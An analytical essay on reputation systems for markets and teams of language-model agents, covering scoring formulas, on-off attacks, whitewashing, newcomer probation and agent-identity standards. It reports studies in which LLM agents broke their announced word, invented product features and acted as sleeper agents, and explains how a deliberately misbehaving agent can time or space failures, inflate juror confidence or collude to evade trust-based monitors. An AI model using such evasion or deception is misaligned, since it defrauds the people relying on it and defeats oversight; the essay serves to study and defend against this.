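Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Lei and colleagues' market with a 2026 model. Other experiments suggest that the choice of model would matter a lot. In a contribution game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), GPT-4o cooperated 99.7% of the time when there was no manager or communication, while Grok cooperated 16% of the time and Qwen never did. GPT-4o is therefore not especially selfish, and a market of Grok or Qwen sellers might contain more fakes.

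*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games of ten rounds each. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. In groups of five agents running on the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its word 15% to 97% of the time, depending on the game. The range was 0% to 62% for Claude and 10% to 99% for Llama. In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan.

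These figures overstate the harm. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama agents usually announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, which left everyone better off. The agents also had to give their intended action and planned announcement separately on the private form, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

Models in the same game reacted very differently to a bad record. All the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. GPT-5.2 agents kept breaking their word at least 90% of the time, even though their ratings of one another stayed near the minimum.

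### Incentives or familiar stories?

One explanation for this behavior is that models respond to incentives much as human sellers do. Another is that a model playing a seller continues a familiar story, in which sellers seek good reviews, cheat when they are short of money and disappear with the takings.

The GPT-4o market fits the second explanation better. The sellers cheated far less than would have maximised their profit, and they became more honest when escrow was introduced, even though they could have cheated without posting any. In the market with ratings only, their reasoning about fakes turned more to deception in rounds 8 to 10, as it would in a story about an exit scam, even though a fake earned the same $6 in every round. However, the prompt had told the sellers that ratings might affect sales. If that were true, ratings would matter less near the end, so the sellers may have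 been responding to the incentives the prompt described rather than the actual ones.

The gossip experiment favours incentives as the explanation, at least for reasoning models. Lowering the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.1 cut cooperation from 97% to 1% for o4-mini and from 80% to 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, and the theoretical threshold lies between those two discount factors. We wouldn't expect this drop if the models were imitating stories about generous or selfish people, though models trained on a lot of game theory might be repeating a textbook answer. Stories about crooked sellers are also a less likely explanation for the expert market results, because the prompts never mentioned sellers or experts.

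*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the two explanations. Agents acting as sellers wrote product listings, and under competitive pressure they invented product features in 63% to 80% of them despite an instruction to be honest. The study compared a market where complaints lowered a seller's rating and sales with one where the rating stayed high whatever the seller wrote. Sellers invented much less when lying reduced their sales, but this depended on a short note, sent after their rating dropped, that asked them to reconsider the possible cause. Stating the rating rule in the prompt didn't lead to the same self-correction in their reasoning.

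The note makes the result harder to interpret, because sellers who could lie freely never received it. Yang and colleagues report that a placebo with the same timing didn't account for the effect, so the sellers seem to have responded to the penalty, though they didn't connect it with their own lies until they were prompted. A model that reasons better should need less prompting, which would make it more honest while its reputation is worth keeping and quicker to notice when that stops being true.

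## How quickly can a score expose an agent that turns?

An agent's score can't start to fall until the group has recorded its first bad act. How much more harm the agent can do before the group excludes it depends on the formula, and the plain Beta score reacts very slowly. If a group excludes any agent whose score drops below 0.3, an agent with 10 good acts on its record could misbehave 24 times and remain a member, and one with 50 good acts could do so 118 times.

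The two usual remedies are to count each failure more heavily than each success and to discount old evidence so that a long good record offers less protection, but both also hurt honest agents.

### Counting failures more heavily

With a penalty factor of 10, each bad act counts as ten:

score = (good + 1) / (good + 10 × bad + 2)

| Bad acts so far | Score after 10 good acts | Score after 50 good acts |
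|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.823 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.262 (excluded) | 0.622 |
| 11 | | 0.315 |
| 12 | | 0.297 (excluded) |

The group now excludes the first agent after 3 bad acts and the second after 12. This is much faster than before, but an agent can still commit about one extra bad act before exclusion for every four or five good ones.

The penalty is hard on honest agents of ordinary ability. Under this formula, the score of an agent that is right 80% of the time tends towards 0.286, so the group will eventually exclude it. In the invoice example, B and C had each been right on 16 of 20 invoices, which gives them 17/58, or 0.293. The rule would exclude both honest agents and leave A, which is planning a fraud, to decide alone. New agents are also at risk, because a single mistake in their first four answers is enough for exclusion, and an agent that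 is 95% accurate has a nearly one-in-five chance of making one.

In the long run, a factor of 10 and a threshold of 0.3 let an agent fail on up to 19% of its acts. A factor of 50 would lower this limit to about 4.5%, but then only very accurate agents could stay. A group can't set the limit much below its honest members' failure rate without excluding them, and an adversary that knows the limit can keep its own failure rate just under it.

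### Forgetting old evidence

A forgetting factor of 0.9 caps a record at the equivalent of ten acts, so good behaviour eventually stops adding protection. If the group also keeps the penalty factor of 10, it excludes an agent after 3 bad acts, whether that agent has 50 good acts or 5,000. It excludes an agent with only 10 good acts after 2 bad ones.

But bad acts fade at the same rate as good ones, and after seven rounds a failure has lost half its weight. This allows an on-off attack, in which an agent alternates between good and bad conduct so that its score can recover between bad acts. An agent with a long clean record drops from 0.917 to 0.476 when it misbehaves once, and 17 good acts bring it back above 0.8. It can therefore misbehave on every twentieth act indefinitely and still have a score above 0.8 each time. If acts did not fade, it would need 40 good acts after each bad one to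 get back to that level. An agent that only needs to avoid exclusion can misbehave on every seventh act.

Honest agents can't space out their mistakes in this way. Three errors within eight acts are enough to push the score of an agent with a long record below 0.3. An honest agent that is right 90% of the time has more than a one in three chance of making such a cluster of errors in its next 100 acts. The group may therefore exclude an honest agent that fails 10% of the time and keep an adversary that fails 14% of the time but spaces its failures evenly.

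### Attacks timed to the system's memory

Researchers met this problem in wireless sensor networks, where small devices pass on one another's measurements and a poor radio link can make an honest device look malicious. Chae, Dipippo and Sun (2012), in *Predictability trust for Wireless Sensor Networks*, argue that devices need a way to regain trust, because otherwise occasional failures lead to false alarms, and that existing schemes for regaining trust couldn't tell temporary errors from an on-off attack. They propose a scheme to tell them apart. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) develops the idea further and tests it in simulations. The scheme in *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* is harsher and counts each device's past misbehaviour against it.

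Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, combine memory with an asymmetric penalty for use in peer-to-peer networks. Their score has three parts: recent conduct, average past conduct, and the difference between the two. In one of their settings, the formula is

trust = 0.2 × recent + 0.8 × past + g × (recent − past)

where g is 0.05 when conduct is improving and 0.2 when it is getting worse. If a participant with a perfect past suddenly does everything wrong, its trust falls from 1 to 0.6. If one with a completely bad past suddenly does everything right, its trust rises from 0 to only 0.25.

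They also suggest giving extra weight to the worst periods when averaging past scores. If an agent scored 0.9 in one period and 0.1 in another, the plain average is 0.5. Weighting each period by one divided by its score lowers the average to 0.18.

To compare settings, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu measured the burden on an attacker as the average gap between how well a participant behaves and how much trust it gets. The burden is high when the attacker has to behave well for a long time before the system trusts it, and low when it can misbehave while trust is still high. In simulations, attackers switched between good and bad conduct every 10 periods. Their burden was 0.63 times as high with a memory of 5 periods as with a memory of 10, and 3.02 times as high with a memory of 15. The longest memory also came with more weight on the past, so memory length may not explain the whole difference.

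An attacker that knows the length of the memory can minimize its effort by switching at exactly that interval. Sudden switches at regular intervals also took attackers less effort than random switches or a gradual decline. Lengthening the memory helps but takes more storage, so Srivatsa and colleagues keep detailed records of recent periods and increasingly coarse summaries of older ones, which lets eight numbers cover 256 periods. With a plain memory of 10 periods, an agent that had misbehaved for 100 periods could recover its score in 10. Recovery takes much longer with the summaries, though any misconduct still disappears from the record after 256 periods.

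For language-model agents, a short memory makes sense if the main worry is an honest principal who replaces the model, but much less sense if the agent is changing its conduct on purpose. One argument for a short memory is a result by the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas, cited by Srivatsa and colleagues, that the most recent period contains all the information a reputation system needs. Srivatsa and colleagues object that this assumes error-free ratings and fully rational participants, and that a longer history smooths out accidental errors.

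The cost measure has a serious gap because it treats all transactions alike. An attacker that behaves well for 99 periods and misbehaves in the one that matters most would appear to incur a high cost. Slow verdicts also reduce the attackers' cost, which fell by 10% when disputes stayed unresolved for 5% of the memory's length and by 34% when they stayed unresolved for 30% of it.

### DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies an asymmetric penalty to teams of language-model agents to stop sleeper agents, which behave normally until a certain condition triggers harmful conduct. A small language model screens the instructions that agents send one another. It lets clearly harmless ones through and refers the rest to a jury of other agents chosen for their trust scores and relevant expertise.

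Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states how confident it is. A rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block, and each vote is weighted by the juror's trust multiplied by its confidence. A juror with trust of 0.6 that claims to be certain therefore has more weight (0.60) than one with trust of 0.9 that is 50% confident (0.45). Because jurors report their own confidence, a dishonest juror can increase its weight by claiming certainty. Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious experts could also get around the jury by backing one another.

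The system then updates the sender's Beta score:

- After a safe verdict, it adds w to the good count.
- After an unsafe verdict, it adds w × penalty factor to the bad count.

The number w is larger for critical tasks, so failing one lowers trust more. This partly corrects value imbalance, although succeeding at one also raises trust more. If an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory. This should work when something in the agent's memory caused the problem, but if the cause is in the underlying model, the replacement will probably have the same problem.

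Li, Hu and colleagues tested the system on programming tasks in four agent frameworks (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The tests included five ordinary tasks for every attack. They compared the system with a policy of excluding an agent after one failed check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | False alarms | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
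| None | 0% | | 85.4% |
| Immediate exclusion | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

In a workload of 500 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, immediate exclusion would stop two or three more attacks than DynaTrust, but the team would complete 92 fewer tasks. This makes it a worse choice than DynaTrust for routine programming, but a better one when an attack does more damage than about 38 failed tasks.

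### What the score added to the content check

Most of the protection didn't come from the score. Li and colleagues also ran the system with some of its parts removed. The table gives simple averages over the twenty combinations of framework and model, which differ slightly from the overall figures above.

| Version | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Screening model only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
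| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Full system without trust updates | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 2.4% |

Updating the scores raised the share of blocked attacks by 12 percentage points, stopping about 60% of the attacks that the system would otherwise have missed. It also cut false alarms by almost two thirds. But the system already blocked 80% of attacks without updates, when it had no record of which agents had misbehaved before.

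It's harder to say how much of that 80% came from reading the messages. The screening model only decides which messages go to the jury, so adding it shouldn't double the number of attacks the jury blocks. The version without updates may still have isolated and replaced some agents, which would explain part of the jump. Li and colleagues also count an attack as blocked when the system responds by isolating or penalizing the agent, so the figures may include some attacks that had already taken effect.

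### Misbehaving from turn 7, excluded at turn 69

Li and colleagues followed one sleeper agent through a 100-turn run that included 20 attacks. Its trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34, recovered somewhat after each drop, and fell below the threshold only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226. The system then replaced the agent. The replacement soon had a score of about 0.95, and another attack at turn 89 was blocked.

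The paper presents the delay as an advantage, because the system tolerates occasional lapses and judges an agent on its overall conduct. The same tolerance keeps false alarms low. But the paper also states that a single malicious action can make trust collapse quickly, which didn't happen here. The delay is about what the formula predicts. With a penalty factor of 10, an agent that misbehaves on one turn in five ends up with a score just below 0.3, so the score takes a while to fall that far.

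For the 62 turns between the first drop and the exclusion, the team depended on the content check to stop each attack. If the check has a 92.4% chance of blocking each attack, independently of the others, an agent that tries five times has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent that tries 20 times has about a 79% chance. The score would have to exclude the agent much earlier to change these odds substantially.

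### When forgetting lets a caught agent return

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a shared service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Cairn uses a Beta score with no extra penalty for failure. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, and the service pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence.

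By this formula, an agent that has just received ten completely negative ratings has a score of 0.18. If nobody uses it for nine days, its score rises to 0.44, close to that of an agent with no ratings. An honest agent with ten perfect ratings loses trust just as quickly, dropping from 0.82 to 0.56 over nine idle days. Fast forgetting therefore lowers the scores of honest agents even if they never make mistakes, especially when they do specialised work that is rarely needed.

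Chard, Ellerm and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones. Cairn detected 95% of them within the planned length of the simulation and the rest when the run continued. Other agents then mostly avoided them, so few new ratings came in and the old ones faded. The caught agents gradually came back into use and gave more wrong answers, and Cairn flagged them again. The detection rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers other agents received before Cairn first caught these agents, or how many more they received each time a caught agent returned.

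This kind of traitor was also easy to catch because it never went back to giving correct answers. An agent that gives one wrong answer and then answers correctly would leave a single bad rating, which loses half its weight in three days.

Using the scores more strictly can make detection worse. In a test with agents that always lied, Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which agents to ask. They measured detection by F1 score, which is 1 when a system finds every liar and accuses nobody else. Choosing at random gave 1.00, and favouring agents with higher scores gave 0.94. A strict filter that used only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence behind it gave 0.07, because the liars stopped getting work and so received no more bad ratings.

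This figure makes the filter look worse than it is, since a lying agent that gets no work can't mislead anyone. But an honest agent that the filter wrongly excludes also gets no work, so it can't show that it is honest. Learning more about a suspected agent requires giving it another task, which may go wrong if the suspicion is right.

### Does exposure come in time?

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, argue that an agent gains little by behaving well at first, because their system will expose it once it misbehaves. The system has a language model read each message between agents and records the model's attention, meaning how strongly its internal components draw on each part of the text. Simple classifiers then use these patterns to look for six faults: factual errors, poor logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and bad writing. The system blocks a message if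 it finds any of them.

In tests with several kinds of attack, this check caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages on questions that the team had answered correctly without an attack. A second rule removes an agent if the check flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions. This rule found every malicious agent and removed no honest ones.

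He, Dai and colleagues didn't test an agent that first behaved well and then turned. Their argument relies on results for agents that attacked persistently, and the removal rule is too slow to support that argument. If an agent turns after 20 good messages, the system needs to flag at least 17 bad ones before it removes the agent. An agent that misbehaves on three messages out of four would never reach the limit, even if the check caught every bad message.

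The argument therefore depends on the check of each message. The check ignores reputation, so an agent can't weaken it by building up trust, but some attacks still get through. If the check misses 16% of false approvals, a fake $10,000 invoice costs the company $1,600 on average, while the company gained at most $80 by giving A extra influence.

An approval of a fake invoice may also be harder to catch than the messages in these tests. It can be clear, relevant and well written, with nothing wrong except that the invoice is fake. The system is weakest at detecting factual errors. Its classifier for factual errors, used alone, wrongly flagged 33% of the training messages that had none, so He and colleagues send uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. A web search is unlikely to reveal whether a supplier sent a particular invoice.

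If the check misses the first false approval, exposing the agent afterwards doesn't recover the money. Suppose an agent with 50 good acts tries to steal $10,000 by approving fake $100 invoices, and the company pays every invoice the agent approves until its score gets it excluded. With a penalty factor of 10, the company loses $1,200 before exclusion. Adding a forgetting factor of 0.9 cuts the loss to $300. If the agent instead approves one fake $10,000 invoice, the company loses the full amount under either rule, unless it limits what a trusted agent can approve. Even the $300 loss assumes that the company discovers each fake before the next one arrives.

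## How should an agent with no record be treated?

Excluding a bad agent protects a group only if the agent can't come back under another name. A returning agent and an honest newcomer both have an empty record, so the group has to treat them alike. If it trusts newcomers, a bad agent can shed its record by changing its name, known as whitewashing, without penalty. Distrusting newcomers makes whitewashing pointless, but an honest newcomer may then never get the first job it needs to build a record.

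An agent gains by taking a new name when its score is lower than the score newcomers start with. If newcomers start at 1, an agent gains by switching after a single recorded mistake. If they start at 0.5, as with the Beta score, it gains once its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, so an agent that the group excluded for falling below 0.3 would return with a higher score. If they start at 0, as in EigenTrust, a new name never helps, but a market that always hires the highest scorer would then never hire a newcomer.

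In a fixed team, the cold start does little harm. Under log-odds weights, a newcomer with a score of 0.5 has no influence on a yes/no vote, but it still answers every question, and each verdict adds to its record.

Newcomers to an agent market first have to find work, and market designs handle this differently. *Anduin* (2026) derives ratings from payments, so a new provider has no rating until a buyer with overlapping purchases adopts it. New buyers may start from curated lists. *Internet 3.0* (2025) guarantees every agent some visibility in its rankings and lets the operator increase a newcomer's visibility based on outside certificates. The guarantee also covers cheats that return, as the simulated sellers of Lei and colleagues did, and cheats that register many names at once.

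### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation is possible when players can freely take new names. In their game, a large population meets in random pairs every round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what a name has done, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a new arrival.

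If names were permanent, players could keep each other honest by cheating only those who had broken the rules in the previous round. A player who cheated would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round. If new names are free, this fails because a cheater can return as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. Threatening to stop cooperating forever if anyone cheats works in theory, but a single malicious player or mistake would end all cooperation.

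In a more robust arrangement, players cooperate with others of their own standing, but established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept this as their dues. A public random signal determines the rounds in which this happens. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then averages slightly less than 0 in its first round, instead of 1. For an established player, the loss from starting over as a newcomer exactly cancels the gain from cheating.

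Newcomers recover about half of this loss later, when they collect dues from others. If a is the share of players who leave each round, the average payoff is

1 − a / (2 − a)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when players stay for ten rounds on average and 14% when they stay for four, so dues are a heavier burden in a market where agents come and go quickly.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than letting established players take something from newcomers. Established players have to be better off than newcomers by some minimum amount, or players would cheat and start again as newcomers. Taking from newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to someone else. The group could spare newcomers after any round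 in which nobody cheated, but in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be spared.

By the same reasoning, starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient than making them pay dues, but this conclusion doesn't fully apply to language-model agents. In the game, all players are equally able, and reputation serves only to motivate them. A company that hires an unfamiliar agent also needs to know how accurate the agent is, which it can learn by giving the agent small jobs but not by cheating it.

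### The price of deterring a betrayal

Suppose a trusted agent earns 4 per round, a newcomer earns 1 per round for its first k rounds, and future earnings count as much as present ones. An agent that loses its name and starts again as a newcomer gives up 3 in each of the next k rounds, or 3k. A betrayal worth 30 is therefore unprofitable only if k is greater than 10.

With k set at 11, every honest newcomer also gives up 33. An agent that stays for 100 rounds loses 8% of its earnings (367 instead of 400), while one that stays for 20 loses 41% (47 instead of 80). If running the agent costs 2 per round, it has lost 11 by the end of its probation and doesn't break even until its 17th round, so an honest developer who expected to stay for only 16 rounds would do better not to enter.

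If one newcomer in a hundred is planning a betrayal, the other 99 give up a total of 3,267 to deter it. This may be worthwhile if the victims would lose far more than the 30 that the cheat gains. Customers benefit if newcomers earn less because they charge lower prices, but not if the newcomers are sitting idle, which benefits nobody.

A fixed probation may be too short for a successful agent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose business grows with both its score and the amount of evidence behind it. A better reputation brings in more fees but also more money to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, could steal all of it, and would then have to spend $95 to re-enter the market. After that expense, stealing earns more than a round of honest work if the agent handles over $100 per round. The value of future work raises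 this threshold, but the temptation still grows as customers entrust the agent with more money.

Their model also allows the agent to keep its old name after a betrayal. Its score falls, but it keeps the benefit of a long record, which it would lose under a new name. If the score falls only slightly, as under the credibility rule of Ebrahimi and colleagues, the agent has no reason to change its name, so dues for newcomers won't deter it from betrayal.

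### Fees and permanent names

Friedman and Resnick considered replacing dues with an entry fee for each name, so that newcomers could be trusted immediately. If the operator shares the fees among the players, the fee is just a transfer, but players who expect to leave early won't get their money back, and others may stay just to collect. If the operator keeps the fees, they shut out people who can't afford them. In one example, wealthy players feel a fee a hundredth as much as poor ones do. The fee would have to exceed 100 to deter a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1, but a poor player could expect to gain only about 10 from its entire time in the game. In a market for agents, a fee high enough to deter a bank from cheating could likewise be too high for a student to enter.

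Friedman and Resnick therefore prefer names that each person can obtain only once for a given market or community. An intermediary can issue such names without learning who uses which one, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. In their analogy, the applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. The applicant then takes out a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. Waiting before using the name is safer, because the intermediary could otherwise guess that the next new name belongs to the latest applicant.

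Permanent names would make the probation in the example unnecessary. An excluded agent would lose 4 in every remaining round, so an agent with at least eight rounds left would lose more than it gained from a betrayal worth 30. A betrayal worth 1,000 would still benefit any agent with fewer than 250 rounds left.

Ford and Strauss likewise blame disposable names, rather than anonymity, for the lack of accountability online. They propose in-person gatherings where each person receives one pseudonym. An agent can't attend a gathering, and one person may have good reasons to run fifty agents, so the permanent name has to belong to the principal. Each agent can then have its own record under that name.

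### What counts as the same agent?

A principal can change almost everything about an agent and keep its name. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by its identity file, memory and program code. They treat the model and server as replaceable, so an agent that moves to another model is still the same agent, while a copy that someone runs independently with its own private memory is a new one. They point out that a stable name alone can't identify an agent, because copying an agent to two servers also copies its name. Their system therefore lets only one copy at a time act with the agent's authority.

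This is a sensible way to decide who must finish a job the agent accepted. It is less suitable for reputation, because a track record is useful only if it predicts behaviour, which depends partly on the model. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that an agent will behave the same way after its model changes.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure, then pressed them to break workplace rules. Across 5,760 runs, Gemma 4 followed the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash 93.8%. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance, but Gemma did better than both. Restarting an agent on the same model made no significant difference.

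If an operator switched from Gemma to GLM, violations would more than double, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The description and memories improved Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models, so agents with the same files may behave differently. Kang and colleagues used invented memories and tested only rule-following, so their results don't show how much accuracy at ordinary work would change.

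An agent's past answers are evidence of the skill of the combination of model, prompt and tools that produced them, so they should count for less when any of these changes. Suppose agent A's principal installs a new model, and the company in the invoice example then counts each of A's 20 correct answers as a tenth of an answer. A's Beta score falls from 0.955 to 0.75 and its log-odds weight from 3.04 to 1.10, so B and C can outvote it until it has built up a new record.

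Discounting errors in the same way would let a principal improve a bad record by changing the model. An agent with 4 right answers and 16 wrong ones has a score of 0.227, and counting every answer at a tenth of its weight would raise it to 0.35, above an exclusion threshold of 0.3. Keeping errors at full weight prevents this but penalises a principal who has fixed a real fault. A reasonable compromise is to restore the agent's standing once the new version passes a test, unless the errors looked deliberate.

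Evidence of deliberate harm should stay on the principal's record through every change of name, model or prompt. A principal can turn a helpful model into a saboteur with a few sentences of instructions, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did in their experiments. For the same reason, an agent doesn't deserve trust just because another principal's agent behaved well on the same model.

A clean copy of an excluded agent should normally inherit that agent's bad record. An exception is reasonable if the fault was in the old agent's memory, for instance because a malicious document had planted an instruction there, and the copy starts without that memory.

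### When someone sells a good name

The principal behind an agent can change too. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models a market where a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes hands. Firms then trade names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If there were, customers would pay well for anything sold under a good name, so bad firms would want to buy one too.

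*Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) finds, in a related model, that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. An owner who plans to leave the market therefore has a reason to behave well to the end, which would ease the exit problem. In Filipovich's (2000) models, however, which have a finite number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names doesn't improve outcomes and can make them worse.

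In the example with an 11-round probation, trade in trusted names could either deter or encourage betrayal. Buying a trusted name saves a newcomer 33 in lost earnings, so honest newcomers would pay up to 33 for one. At that price, a cheat who bought a name to carry out a betrayal worth 30 would lose 3. But if many agents left the market while few entered, the price might fall to 10, and the cheat would skip probation and make a profit of 20.

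Making sales visible may help. Deb (2012) finds in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* that customers can continue to trust a name after a sale they know about, and that competent firms can set themselves apart through the names they buy. Under ERC-8004, as Gatta and colleagues explain, a token represents each agent, and the registry records which blockchain address controls it. Transferring the token to another address would leave a trace, but a seller could avoid this by giving the buyer the old address's secret key. When a market learns of a sale, it should judge the buyer's honesty by the buyer's own history, and keep the agent's accuracy record only if the buyer leaves the model, prompt and tools unchanged.

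### Tying agents to their principals

A market can make a bad record follow a principal only if it can reliably link the principal to its agents. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, a profile of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a responsible human. They want to stop a principal from building an agent's reputation and then secretly swapping the model. The behaviour profile should reveal a new model that acts differently, but probably not one that imitates its predecessor until it gets a valuable job. In that case, the link to a human would matter more than the fingerprint.

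Standards for such links are still at an early stage. Agent identity was a recurring theme at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Flanagan (2026) reports on discussions in two working groups in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* One group maintains OAuth, the protocol that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. The other, WIMSE, works on identities for running software.

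The two groups discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it. The difference matters for reputation because thousands of principals may run the same program. The IETF's minutes from a June OAuth meeting (2026) already separated the two identifiers. They also list seven proposals for how a user or agent delegates authority to another, and include the question of whether these should be merged.

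A separate session dealt with tracing an agent's actions back to the person who authorised them. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session on this topic in May. The IETF declined in July, but the subject returned in November. The draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) describes records that would let an investigator reconstruct the chain from a user's intention, through each delegation, to the final action. If an agent hires another agent that steals money, an investigator could use these records to find out who authorised what.

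None of this is a finished system. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) stresses that the OAuth group's discussion of a proposal doesn't make it a standard. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that a February concept paper from the US standards agency NIST drew over 600 formal responses. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards directly aimed at AI agents had reached final status. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps that still need work.

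Flanagan considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify agents, but worries about what identification would reveal about their users. Her example is someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent used the same identifier with every service, the services could combine what they knew about that person. She points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission to do something without necessarily learning who gave it.

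Friedman and Resnick faced the same trade-off when deciding how widely a permanent name should apply. Using one name for all online auctions makes it harder to escape a bad record, but a person who sells both sex toys and children's toys may not want buyers to know that the same person sells both.

Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another or share a registrar. They prefer identifiers that anyone can create from a cryptographic key. This keeps entry open, but a cheat can create another identifier unless each key can be traced to a responsible principal.

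Permanent pseudonyms would answer much of the privacy objection, though someone would still have to check that nobody gets two. But a pseudonym alone only lets a market exclude an agent that cheats. It doesn't give a customer who has lost $10,000 a principal to sue or a deposit to claim. It therefore makes sense to accept pseudonyms for small jobs and require an identifiable principal for large ones, unless the agent has deposited enough money to cover the loss.

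### Scoring newcomers sooner

A group can shorten the cold start by giving newcomers test items with known answers. The company could send an unfamiliar agent 20 old invoices that it has already checked, and require at least 17 correct answers. An agent with 95% accuracy would pass about 98% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy less than 2% of the time. An agent with 80% accuracy would pass about 41% of the time, so the company would need a longer test to separate good agents from mediocre ones. The test items have to be new to the agent, or it may already know the answers.

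A newcomer can also answer real questions alongside established agents without its answers counting at first. This requires little more than computing time and tests the agent on current work. But its answers can be scored only as verdicts arrive, whereas testing it on old invoices gives an immediate result.

Asking an agent how it would behave is much less useful. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including runs where it later broke them. Small differences in conduct also take many tests to detect. Each model's compliance rate in that experiment came from about 480 runs, and a company that ran only 20 tests would probably not have noticed that GLM broke the rules twice as often as Gemma.

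The average accuracy of past newcomers can be a better starting score than an arbitrary 0.5. If three quarters of them were honest agents with 90% accuracy and the rest were returning cheats that were right 20% of the time, the average would be 72.5%. The group could start each newcomer at that score and give the score the weight of only a few answers. Whitewashing would still hurt honest newcomers, because every cheat that returns lowers the average they start from.

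None of these methods reveals an agent's intentions, and faster scoring makes it easier for a cheat to start again. If tests cut the probation in the example from 11 rounds to 2, an honest newcomer gives up only 6 instead of 33, but so does an agent that has just gained 30 by betraying the group and returned under a new name. An operator that wants to accept newcomers quickly therefore has to deter agents from discarding their names in some other way, such as charging an entry fee or permanently linking each agent to its principal.

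## What happens to reputation where anyone can register an agent?

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for posting feedback on agents, went live on 29 January 2026. It has no entry fee beyond a small network charge and no check on who is behind an agent. One person can register a thousand agents, and an agent with bad ratings can drop its name and register again.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard so that agents from different organisations could deal with one another without prior trust. It has three public registries, kept on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls:

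- The identity registry gives each agent a number and can point to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work.

The designers wanted security to match the stakes, so client feedback might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would need stronger checks. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation registry on the three networks it studied up to 13 May 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits the validation registry for much the same reason. Feedback was therefore the only one of the standard's trust signals in use, whatever the stakes.

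Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

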